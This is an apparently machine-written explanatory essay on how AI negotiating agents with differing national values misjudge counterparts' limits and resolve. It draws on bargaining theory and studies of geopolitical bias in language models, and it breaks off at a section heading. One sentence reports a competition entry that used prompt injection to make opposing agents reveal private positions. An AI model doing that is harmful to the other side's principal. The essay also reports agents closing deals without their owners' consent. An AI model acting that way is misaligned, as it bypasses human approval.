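# How AI negotiators with different national values misjudge each other's limits and resolve

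## What a negotiator has to guess about the other side

In a negotiation, parties with different interests try to agree on terms that each prefers to no agreement. Usually each party knows its own position and has to guess the other's. A buyer knows the most it would pay but not the least the seller would take, and the seller has the opposite problem. Much of bargaining theory concerns how people make these guesses, why they get them wrong, and what consequences the errors have.

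An AI agent can now do some of this bargaining by writing offers, reading replies, and accepting or refusing on behalf of a state, firm or person, whom economists call its principal. Agents from different countries may also have different values, because of how a developer trained them or the goals a ministry gave them. Such an agent has to predict what a counterpart that weighs outcomes differently will do. If it predicts badly, two governments could lose a deal that both wanted or, in a military crisis, one could push the other further than it meant to.

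### A seller at 60 and a buyer at 100

Suppose one state wants to sell a year's supply of electricity, a neighbouring state wants to buy it, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate the price. The seller's agent will not accept less than $60 million, and the buyer's agent will not pay more than $100 million. Each agent knows its own limit but not the other's.

These limits are reservation points, the worst terms a party will accept before it prefers no deal. A reservation point depends heavily on the outside option, which is what the party gets without a deal. Here a third country would pay the seller 60 for the same power, so a lower price from the neighbour would leave the seller worse off. The buyer could run its own old coal plants for 100. Reservation points can also reflect concerns other than money. A government that dislikes depending on a rival might refuse to pay more than 85 for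 the imported power, even if running its coal plants would cost 100, because avoiding that dependence is worth 15 to it. Two governments with the same outside option can therefore have different reservation points, which is one way national values affect a negotiation. The seller's 60 and the buyer's 100 already include any such concerns.

Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this set of prices is the bargaining range. A deal anywhere in the range creates a surplus, or total gain over no deal, of 40, which the price divides between the two sides. At 70, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30. If the buyer's limit had been 55, the range would have been empty and the agents would have been right to part without a deal. A failed negotiation therefore doesn't prove that either agent misjudged anything, and an observer needs to know both reservation points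 to tell whether one did.

Resolve is how much loss, delay or risk a party will bear before it gives way, and it can differ between parties with the same limit. For example, two buyers might each be willing to pay at most 100. One is short of fuel with winter three weeks away, and agrees to 90 on the second day. The other holds out at 70 for two months. In a sale, resolve mostly affects how long the talks last and where the price falls within the range both sides would accept. In a confrontation over territory, where holding out may mean war, a wrong guess about resolve can do far more damage than a wrong guess about terms.

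Neither agent can look up the other's limit or resolve, so each infers them from signals, which are words, offers or acts such as an opening bid of 50, a long silence or a threat to buy elsewhere. Signals that require no sacrifice from the sender are weak evidence. For example, buyers with limits of 75 and 100 both have good reason to say they cannot pay more than 75. States face the same difficulty in diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, draw on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Jervis and the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that states' preferences are partly private, their beliefs about each other are noisy, and they misrepresent both their preferences and their actions for strategic reasons.

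How an agent reads a signal also depends on its second-order belief, which is what it thinks the other side believes about it. Suppose the buyer offers 65. If the seller's agent thinks the buyer puts the seller's limit at about 60, the offer looks like an ordinary low bid from someone who may have much more to spend. If it thinks the buyer puts the seller's limit at 80, the same offer looks like one the buyer expects to fail, and the seller's agent may conclude that the buyer cannot afford 80 or is not bargaining seriously.

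### What a misprediction is

A misprediction is an error in one side's belief about the other's reservation point, resolve or next move. An agent can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The seller's agent might correctly put the buyer's limit at 100 but expect the buyer to concede after two rounds when the buyer is prepared to hold out for twenty. Or it might judge both the limit and the resolve well but expect a counteroffer of 75, when the buyer instead breaks off talks for a week to consult its capital.

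Some of these errors are easier to measure than others. An experimenter who assigned both sides' limits can check a guess about a limit to the dollar, and can check a guess about the next move as soon as the next message arrives. Resolve is harder to measure because it shows only when one side pushes. If the agents settle in round three, nobody learns whether the buyer would have held out until round twenty.

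Errors can also be scattered or biased. Suppose the seller's agent negotiates the same sale a hundred times, always with a buyer whose limit is 100. If its estimates range from 80 to 120 and average 100, its errors are scattered. If they cluster around 80, it is biased. Gathering more evidence about the buyer or averaging several estimates usually reduces scatter. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because the average of estimates near 80 is also near 80.

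A difference in values seems more likely to produce systematic errors than random ones. An agent that puts great weight on energy security may assume that every buyer does, and so overestimate what a buyer with other priorities would pay. A seller that overestimates the buyer's limit risks asking for more than the buyer can pay and losing the sale, while one that underestimates it sells for less than it could have got.

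### Language model agents and their values

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that lets it act. A negotiating agent reads the counterpart's messages, writes replies and can record an acceptance. Before the talks start, it usually receives a system prompt, a written instruction that gives its role, its goals and often its limit. The seller's 60 may be only a line in that prompt.

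A limit written into an AI agent's instructions is less firm than the one in a textbook. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an account of experiments by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues, describes an agent whose user hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone. The agent bargained the seller down from about $1,000 and then bought at $900. The other side therefore has to guess the price at which the agent will actually stop, which may differ from what its user wrote. The limit also may not stay private. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) summarises a competition between AI negotiators run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins. One entry got opposing agents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, which slips instructions to a model into the text it reads.

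The word "belief" needs some care when applied to AI negotiators. A researcher can ask a selling agent to estimate the buyer's limit or infer an estimate from the agent's offers, and the two may disagree. The agent might answer "about 95" and then accept 65 without pushing for more.

An agent can acquire national values in three ways. The first is through training, because the developer chooses the texts the model learns from and the people whose ratings shape its answers, and both choices may leave national leanings in the model. The second is through a written instruction or persona, such as a system prompt assigning the agent to represent a government that ranks sovereignty above price. The third is through the language the agent works in, since a model may respond differently to the same problem in Arabic and in English. Agents are value-divergent if they weigh outcomes by different value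 systems, however they acquired them.

These influences can conflict when one country's ministry instructs a model that another country's firm trained. Governments have noticed the problem. Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026) records a panel in Delhi in February 2026 at which Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the German Foreign Office, said the ministry had chosen to focus on open-source AI. He worried that many of the leading open models now come from China. In November 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev recommended "specifically Russian models" for preparing negotiations, according to the news agency report *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (ПРАЙМ, 2026).

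A written instruction may also change how an agent sounds without changing what it will accept. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with no national element, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Their answers went into a system prompt for each person's agent. The agents followed the instructions on style; one haggled as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Yet agents told to bargain aggressively gained no measurable advantage from it. Their items sold for roughly $6 more, but almost all of that gap came from the higher asking prices their owners had named in the interviews. The experiment covered one small market among colleagues and used models from a single developer, but it suggests that agents with different national values could mistake a counterpart's tough national persona for a tough limit.

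### How far governments and firms use AI to negotiate

The diplomatic uses of AI that officials describe in public are advising human negotiators and helping them prepare. Dmitriev says a negotiator can load data into a model, ask what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully, but a person must always check the result. The German Foreign Office uses AI to work through the many documents from which diplomats piece together other countries' positions, and Leuner's colleague Norman Schulz told the Delhi audience that it would not replace human decisions. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes chatbots that American diplomats have built for negotiation training. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), Esther Mireku of Ghana's Environmental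 Protection Authority said that one tool for climate negotiators "helps you understand your position, but also the perspectives of others".

None of these officials describes an AI agent that makes offers to another state on its own. This is only limited evidence that no such agent exists because, as Pozniak and Sania point out, governments have strategic reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI, and the most important uses are the least visible.

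Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and around a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, a group of Walmart managers and academics, describes how the company now uses a chatbot to negotiate with these suppliers' human staff. How much such systems decide alone varies. The trade publication PYMNTS lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone together as running AI negotiators at scale, with binding contracts. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics research centre MIT CTL, reports that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for some low-cost, frequently bought goods without human approval, while Vodafone's is semi-autonomous and a human expert approves Maersk's final agreements. In November 2026, Amazon's software marketplace began to let companies give agents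 a budget and permission to buy. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes these agents selecting and buying software, but not haggling. An executive at a partner firm expected people to stay involved in deals of seven figures and up.

The electricity example assumes that agents negotiate for both sides and that nobody approves the outcome. Project Deal is a small real case of this. Over one week, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without going back to their owners for consent, and the employees then handed over the goods. Anthropic said it did not think agents should work this way in the real world.

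### Two questions

Testing whether agents with different values misjudge each other more than similar agents do requires comparing mixed pairs, in which the agents' values differ, with matched pairs, in which they are the same. Differences in bargaining skill can distort this comparison. In Project Deal, some agents ran on a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others on a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. The people whom Haiku represented did not seem to notice that they had done worse. A similar gap between an American and a Chinese model could reflect bargaining skill alone, not national values. Even a gap caused by values would not establish that the agents mispredicted each other, since agents with different priorities may reach different prices while reading each other accurately.

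Better models or better instructions might reduce these errors. The principals can also change the protocol, which is the set of rules for who may say, offer, reveal or verify what, and when. Project Deal had almost no such rules, and its agents found each other, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language. Two states trading electricity could agree on a stricter protocol before their agents exchange any offers.

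## How national values get into a model and into its bargaining limits

Comparing mixed pairs of agents with matched pairs is only useful if models from different countries have different values. Since early 2025, several research groups have looked for such differences, mostly by asking models for their opinions on disputes between states. The results show which positions the models favor, but they are much weaker evidence of what an agent would accept in a negotiation.

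### Do Chinese and American models lean differently?

The most detailed comparison is *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers questioned five Chinese models, five American models and one European model about seven topics in US-China relations, in English and in Mandarin. The models could strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each statement, and the researchers scored each answer from −2 (most pro-Chinese) to +2 (most pro-American). They repeated each version of a statement 64 times and collected 19,712 responses.

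A model that agrees with whatever it reads can look biased on a test like this, so Guey and colleagues also tested the reverse of every statement. For example, one version called a formal American promise to defend Taiwan mainly stabilising for the region, and the other called it mainly destabilising. If a model agrees with both, its two scores cancel to zero. A model with a settled position agrees with one and rejects the other, so both scores point the same way. The European model, Mistral Small, agreed with statements more readily than any other model but came out neutral, at +0.05. The Chinese model Qwen's answers changed with the wording as much as Mistral's, but it still leaned toward China, at −0.73.

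The Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all of them scored below zero, from DeepSeek at −1.19 to GLM at −0.35. The American models averaged +0.12, ranging from Gemini at −0.28 to GPT-4o-mini at +0.52. After a correction for running 11 tests at once, only four models still differed reliably from zero, all of them Chinese. The gap between the two groups therefore comes mostly from the Chinese models, which lean more consistently in one direction than the American ones do.

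The size of the gap depended heavily on the topic.

| Topic | Chinese models | American models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar dominance and BRICS | −1.16 | −1.02 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.77 | −0.39 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.03 | +0.87 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | −0.72 | +0.23 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | −0.94 | +0.14 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | −0.99 | +0.19 | 1.18 |
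| Taiwan | −0.68 | +0.82 | 1.50 |

Both groups leaned toward the Chinese position on the dollar and tariffs. They were furthest apart on sovereignty and territory, where governments are also least willing to compromise. Even there, the group averages hide a lot of variation. DeepSeek scored −1.77 on Taiwan, while Qwen and GLM were both within 0.05 of zero.

The language of the question mattered about as much as the country of the developer. Asking in Mandarin moved all 11 models toward China, by 0.84 on average, while Portuguese, added as a control, moved them by only 0.12. There were exceptions on single topics. On Taiwan, for example, the American model Grok 4.3 became more pro-American in Mandarin, going from 1.01 to 1.70. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) likewise found that the language of a question can change how the same systems assess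 the war in Ukraine. Whether language also changes the deals that agents strike is a separate question.

### Tests in which the developer's country predicts little

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what a state should do in 400 expert-written scenarios. In one of them, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers swapped country names in and out to turn the scenarios into 66,473 questions. One Chinese model, Qwen2 72B, and two American ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

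The seven models also often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. All seven are now well out of date, but if newer models do the same, an agent could bargain harder because its instructions say it represents the United States, even if nobody told it to be tough.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the texts of 5,555 contested UN General Assembly resolutions. Each model, without representing any country, chose to support, oppose or abstain on each resolution. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them and DeepSeek 37.8%. Chupilkin then placed models and states on one scale, using a political science method that puts voters close together if they vote the same way on divisive resolutions. For the years since 2001, all four models were further from the United States than from any other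 permanent member of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was closest to France.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5 has Russian loyalties. A simpler measure of agreement in the same study puts it closest to China, largely because both support most resolutions. Many of these resolutions state principles that are easy to endorse. All four models supported a resolution on the right to food, which the General Assembly adopted by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. A government may vote against such a text because of what it implies for trade or technology transfer, while a model that judges only the wording has less reason to object.

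*PowerBench* (2026) measures how the countries of the user and the target affect whether 24 models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. American targets got the least protection, and the bias between the United States and China ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models. The researchers had expected any such bias to follow the developer's country.

These results and those of Guey and colleagues could both hold if the developer's country matters mainly on disputes that its government watches closely. Beijing closely watches disputes over Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, but not most General Assembly resolutions. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has run both kinds of test on the same models in a single study.

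### How models picture other governments

A negotiating agent also needs to predict what the other government will refuse. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tested this more directly than the opinion surveys do. They told four models to vote as each permanent member's representative on 66 failed Security Council draft resolutions, then compared the answers with the real votes. A simulated vote in favour scored +1 if the country had voted against, and the reverse error scored −1. Errors involving an abstention counted half as much.

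Every model overestimated how agreeable the Western powers had been. The totals for the United States ran from +16 to +24.5, and those for Britain and France were also well above zero. Qwen, the Chinese model, overestimated American support by 22.33 points, close to the 24.5 of the French model Mistral. An agent with this error would expect the United States to sign texts that it had blocked or declined to support. The error is systematic, so asking the same model again wouldn't remove it.

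The pattern was less stable for China and Russia. GPT-4o-mini scored −30 for each, meaning it predicted far more opposition than the record shows, while the other three models slightly overestimated China's support. A total near zero, like Qwen's 1.5 for Russia, could also result from many errors that cancel out. The four models are fairly small and older than the best current ones, which may reproduce the voting records more accurately.

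Another test by Choi and colleagues is harder to interpret. They falsely told the models that one permanent member had vetoed each of several hundred adopted resolutions, and asked which member it was. Mistral named Russia 584 times out of about 650. The researchers count this as bias against Russia, but Moscow has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member, so someone who accepted the false premise could reasonably give the same answer.

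### Where the lean comes from

Developers train a language model in two main stages. They pre-train it on a huge collection of text, then post-train it with chosen examples and ratings that shape how it answers. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. They gave each model descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and had it choose which side had acted more justifiably.

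Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It was the only one of the four Chinese models to end up clearly pro-Chinese, and another, Yi, moved slightly the other way. With only seven small models, this pattern could still be chance. Bladon and Bent also accept that the models before post-training may have had preferences that a multiple-choice test didn't bring out.

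Because the pull of Mandarin affected models from every country, Guey and colleagues think it comes instead from the Chinese text that all those models learned from. Both accounts could be right, with the text setting what a model associates with each language and post-training setting its default. Buyl and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, list three ways a developer's region can shape a model: the choice of training text, the languages it has to support, and moderation rules that follow local norms or law. They point out that outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

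Instructions can outweigh all of this, at least in short tests. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models a neutral description of a historical event and two national accounts of it, and asked which account was correct. On events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. With the same instruction, GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, went from choosing the American account in 71% of cases to choosing the Chinese one in all of them. Asking the models to be unbiased had little effect.

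A ministry's written brief may therefore matter more than the model's country of origin. But each of these percentages is based on 42 answers, and choosing between two prepared accounts is much easier than holding a position through twenty rounds of offers.

### What governments require of a model's values

China regulates model values directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), these regulations extend the state's wider digital censorship to language models and oblige companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland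 China, so they would not apply to an agent that a Chinese ministry builds for its own use. But if the ministry starts from a commercial model, its agent also gets whatever changes the developer made to comply.

The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order mainly targets diversity, equity and inclusion, and it doesn't address loyalty to the United States or how a model should weigh American interests. Under this wording, the State Department could presumably still instruct an agent to rank sovereignty above price.

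The order was still taking effect in late 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, made compliance a term of new contracts from December 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on to its contracting staff in May. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of a draft contract clause that included the principles. The clause came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the agency issued its AI contract language anyway, effective October 19. Four days later, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*,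 reported that the Defense Department had issued its own guidance.

The executive order also lets the budget office make exceptions for national security systems, which could include some of the agents that would advise in a military crisis. The order doesn't cover an American company that buys an agent to negotiate with its suppliers. So a counterpart can't learn much from either country's law about the values of the particular agent it faces, and neither law sets a limit for any negotiation.

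### From a value to a limit

A value can affect a bargain by changing how much weight an agent puts on each issue, how it rates having no deal, and which issues it won't trade at any price.

In the electricity sale, the seller will accept $60 million or more, and the buyer will pay up to $100 million. Suppose the contract must also settle who controls the substation where the power line crosses the border, which the seller controls now and the buyer wants. If the seller's government values keeping control at *w* million dollars, its lowest acceptable price is $60 million if it keeps the substation and $(60 + *w*) million if it gives it up. *w* might be 5 for a government that cares little about territory and 40 for one that cares a great deal. Both governments would sell the power alone for $60 million, so a buyer who discussed only the price would not notice the difference.

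A government weighs no deal against the whole package, including who the counterpart is. The buyer in the earlier example lowered its limit to 85 because it disliked depending on a rival, but the same government might happily pay 100 to an ally. A government may also turn down a profitable price because it considers the division unfair.

Models seem to judge proposals partly by who supports them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two policies from 0 to 100, changing only the named supporter. The policies were a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. GPT-5 gave an average of 80.5 with the United States as supporter and 66.6 with China. Gemini gave 85.0 with the United States and 36.2 with Russia. DeepSeek's scores barely varied by supporter when it gave only a number. When it also had to give a reason, its score fell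 from 84.8 to 61.5 for policies with Chinese support and from 85.2 to 74.8 for those with American support.

The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, and giving a proposal a low score is not the same as refusing it. But an agent that scores a proposal lower because of its source might demand better terms from China than from the European Union for the same contract. China would then misjudge the agent's limit if it relied on what the agent had accepted from others.

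### Issues that are not for sale

Some issues have no finite *w*. People who hold a value as sacred refuse to exchange it for money or other material goods, and they may take the offer itself as an insult. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007). The researchers presented hypothetical peace deals that required the respondents' own side to give up something many of them held sacred. For example, settlers considered deals that gave up land, and refugees considered deals that gave up the right of return.

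Different respondents read different versions of the deal. One contained only the painful compromise. Another added a material benefit, such as money, and a third added a symbolic concession by the other side on something it held sacred itself. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition to the deal, although in ordinary bargaining it should make a deal more acceptable. The symbolic concession reduced both, even though it gave respondents nothing material.

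The participants were members of the public reacting to imagined deals, and a government's negotiators might behave differently. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on the will to fight, similarly reports that attempts to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire. However, not every strongly held position is sacred. *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada*, which summarises Atran's research, says positions harden in this way when they mark a group's identity and members identify strongly with the group and feel it is under threat. A demand that is negotiable in a quiet year might therefore become non-negotiable after a border clash.

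Now suppose the substation stands on the site of a battle that the seller's country commemorates every year, and the buyer's agent doesn't know how much the site matters to the seller. The agent values control at 40, so it would pay up to 140 for the power and the substation together. It guesses that the seller's *w* is 20, so it puts the seller's limit for the package at 80.

At a price of 75 for the power alone, the buyer would gain 25 and the seller 15. If the buyer's guess is right, a price of 95 for power and control would still leave the seller with a gain of 15, while the buyer would gain 45. So the agent offers 95, and the seller refuses.

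The agent takes the refusal as a sign that 20 was too low and raises its offer to 110. If the seller's true *w* were 40, the seller would accept, because its limit for the package would be 100. The higher offer would then have made up for the buyer's misjudgment of the weight.

But the seller treats the site as not for sale. It refuses 110 and would also refuse 140. It would have sold the power alone for anything above 60, which left a range of 40 in which the two sides could have agreed on a price. If the buyer's agent concludes from the refusals that the seller's limit is just very high, it may walk away from a deal that both governments wanted.

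The higher offers could also make agreement harder. Suppose the seller's government reacts as the respondents did in 2007, and after the offer of 110 it won't sell even the power alone for less than 90. The range of prices both sides would accept has then shrunk from 40 to 10 because of an offer the buyer's agent meant as a concession. The seller may also misjudge what the buyer knows, assuming that the buyer understands what the site means and is being deliberately offensive. Public recognition of the seller's claim to the site might do more than another 15 million, perhaps enough to make joint operation of the substation possible. The 2007 experiments support only the claim that such recognition softens opposition, since they didn't test whether anyone would sign an agreement.

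The buyer can't believe every claim that an issue is sacred, because a seller with a *w* of 40 could also call the site untouchable, hoping for an offer of 130. A costly refusal is better evidence. If the seller turns down 140 for the package and then accepts 70 for the power alone, it has given up a large profit that an ordinary trader would have taken.

A counterpart could also mistake an AI agent's evasion for a firm refusal to bargain, when the evasion came from a content filter or a habit learned in post-training and the principal had no view on the matter. In *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek's website 50 geopolitical questions in English. DeepSeek did not answer six of them. Sometimes it began a reply, which the site then replaced with a suggestion to change the subject. In the tests by Guey and colleagues, ByteDance's model took no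 side in about 80% of its answers on the Belt and Road Initiative.

The experiments on sacred values used people, so they don't show that an AI agent becomes less willing to compromise when someone offers it money. An instruction never to trade sovereignty for payment would make an agent refuse the money without making it angry. But an agent might instead imitate the angry reaction, having learned from text by people who react that way. A buyer would need to know which kind of agent it faced, because a higher offer would harm the rest of the deal only with the second kind.

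### How little a survey score says about a limit

For several reasons, we can't infer from the opinion tests alone that an American and a Chinese agent would be furthest apart on Taiwan and closest on the dollar when they bargain.

A score of −0.68 or +0.82 measures how strongly a model agrees with statements about Taiwan. It does not measure how much money, time or risk an agent would give up over them, so two models with the same score could have *w* values of 5 and 40. The opinion may also be irrelevant to the deal. Most commercial contracts concern price, quantity and delivery, and an agent's view of the South China Sea gives it no obvious reason to pay more or less for a shipment of steel.

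The principal's instructions usually set the limit, and the patriot test suggests that they can outweigh a model's default lean. Training probably matters most on issues the instructions don't cover. A prompt might give the seller's agent a minimum price of 60 but leave out the substation, because nobody expected the buyer to raise it. The agent then has to supply its own *w*. It could agree to a clause that its government would never sign, much as all four models in Chupilkin's voting study supported the right to food, which the United States had voted against. Even a counterpart who had studied the government's record would then mispredict the agent.

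Nationality is a poor guide even to a counterpart's opinions. On the South China Sea, two American models, Grok 4.3 (−0.79) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.66), were further apart than the Chinese and American averages. On tariffs, the American model GPT-5.3 (−1.25) was closer to the Chinese position than the Chinese model DeepSeek (−0.68).

An agent that relies on nationality may also expect too much conflict. Before collecting answers, Pacheco and colleagues asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek how far the American and Chinese viewpoints would diverge on each of their 50 questions. ChatGPT predicted strong or extreme divergence on 30 and DeepSeek on 25. The two models' own answers were closer than those predictions suggested, for example on whether Hong Kong is independent. The predictions concerned the two countries and the answers came from two models, so the gap doesn't directly measure error. But it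 shows how an agent could overestimate its distance from a foreign counterpart if it assumes that a model holds the views of its developer's government.

The format of a test also affects its results. DeepSeek marked down Chinese and Russian proposals far more when it had to explain its score. Negotiating agents explain themselves in almost every message, so a survey that collects scores without explanations may miss leanings that would appear in a negotiation.

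None of these studies asked a model for the worst terms it would accept. An experiment with the electricity contract could give every agent the same minimum price and outside option, vary only the model or the value instruction, and have the buyer ask for the substation at 95, 110 and 140. The lowest price at which each agent gave up the substation would show its *w*, and a final offer for the power alone would show whether the earlier offers had raised its limit.

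## Why a wrong belief can stop a deal that both sides want

Whether an agent reaches a deal depends on both its own limit and what the other side thinks that limit is, because the other side bases its offers on that belief. Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to show how beliefs about a counterpart can lead to lost sales, long delays and wars. These models describe people, firms and states, so applying them to AI agents is an extrapolation, and some of their assumptions fit AI agents badly.

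### One final offer

Suppose the buyer's agent in the electricity sale can make only one offer, which the seller's agent must accept or refuse. The limits are still $100 million for the buyer and $60 million for the seller. The buyer's agent believes that the seller's limit is equally likely to be any value between *L* and *H*.

If the agent offers *p* and the seller accepts, the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The agent puts the chance of acceptance at (*p* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*), so its expected gain is

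(100 − *p*) × (*p* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*).

A higher offer raises the chance of a deal but lowers the buyer's gain from it. The buyer's best offer is *p* = (100 + *L*)/2, halfway between its own limit and the lowest limit it thinks the seller could have. If *p* is above *H*, the buyer offers *H* instead, because it expects any seller to accept *H*.

| Buyer's belief about the seller's limit | Offer | Result when the limit is 60 |
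|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 | 70 | Deal; buyer gains 30, seller gains 10 |
| 0 to 80 | 50 | No deal; both lose a surplus of 40 |
| 70 to 110 | 85 | Deal; buyer gains 15, seller gains 25 |

The buyer that offers 50 isn't reckless, because its belief implies a 62.5% chance of a deal. The buyer that offers 85 pays 15 more than it would have paid with the first belief, and 25 more than the seller's minimum. It may never learn that it overpaid, because the seller's acceptance shows only that the minimum was no higher than 85.

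The same calculation applies to a seller making a final demand. A seller with a limit of 60 asks for (60 + *H*)/2, where *H* is now the highest limit it thinks the buyer could have. If it believes the buyer's limit is between 100 and 160, it asks for 110 and loses the sale. Either side loses deals when it expects the counterpart to be softer than it is, and gives away part of the surplus when it expects the counterpart to be tougher.

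A researcher who records only the deal rate will therefore miss about half the errors. Two of the three buyers in the table reached a deal, but one of them had badly misjudged the seller. That buyer's overpayment doesn't reduce the total surplus, but it matters a great deal to the government that pays it.

A vague belief can also prevent a deal, even if it is right on average. A buyer that believes the seller's limit is between 0 and 120 has the right average, 60, but it still offers 50 and gets no deal, because the chance that the seller's limit is very low makes a low offer seem worth the risk. A buyer that believes the limit is between 55 and 65 offers 65 and gets a deal.

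### Deals that fail even when beliefs are correct

Some deals fail even when neither side has a mistaken belief. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) studies a rule under which the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and both sides know this but not each other's actual limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson found a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. The seller asks for two-thirds of its limit plus 25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its limit plus about 8.3. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, the seller asks for 65, the buyer bids 75, and they trade at the midpoint, 70. If the buyer's limit were 80, it would bid only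 61.7, and they would miss a deal worth 20 to them in total.

Each side shades its price, hoping for better terms and accepting some risk of losing the deal. As a result, they trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. They complete only 9/16 (about 56%) of the trades that would benefit both, but realise 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones. If the buyer instead makes one final offer, as in the previous example, the pair completes half of the worthwhile trades and realises 75% of the possible gains.

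*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no other bargaining rule can avoid this loss entirely. The theorem covers one buyer and one seller with one indivisible object. Each knows only its own limit, the limits are statistically independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both sides care only about their expected gain, either can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no set of rules produces a trade every time the buyer's limit is above the seller's.

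It is difficult to pay both sides enough to be honest. Suppose the buyer pays the seller's stated limit and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither side could then improve its price by lying, because its own statement would affect only whether they traded. But the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would receive 100, so someone else would have to supply the missing 40. If limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the smallest subsidy that secures every worthwhile trade averages about 16.7, which is as much as the trades themselves are worth on average.

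Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no voluntary procedure does better in this example than the sealed-price rule, so 27/32 is the most that two strategic bargainers can achieve.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that the seller's limit is below 70 and the buyer's is above 80, because a fixed price of 75 then always works. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. Language models might break another of the theorem's conditions by telling the truth even when lying would get them a better price. Two agents that honestly stated their limits, say 60 and 100, and split the difference would never miss a worthwhile deal, but an agent that misstated its limit could exploit an honest one. Anyone designing a sealed-bid protocol for AI agents would therefore need to know whether the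 agents using it would be honest.

These results give experiments with AI agents a baseline. If half of the worthwhile deals between an American and a Chinese agent fail, the cause could be ordinary strategic shading by two agents that understand each other well.

### When both sides expect to win a fight

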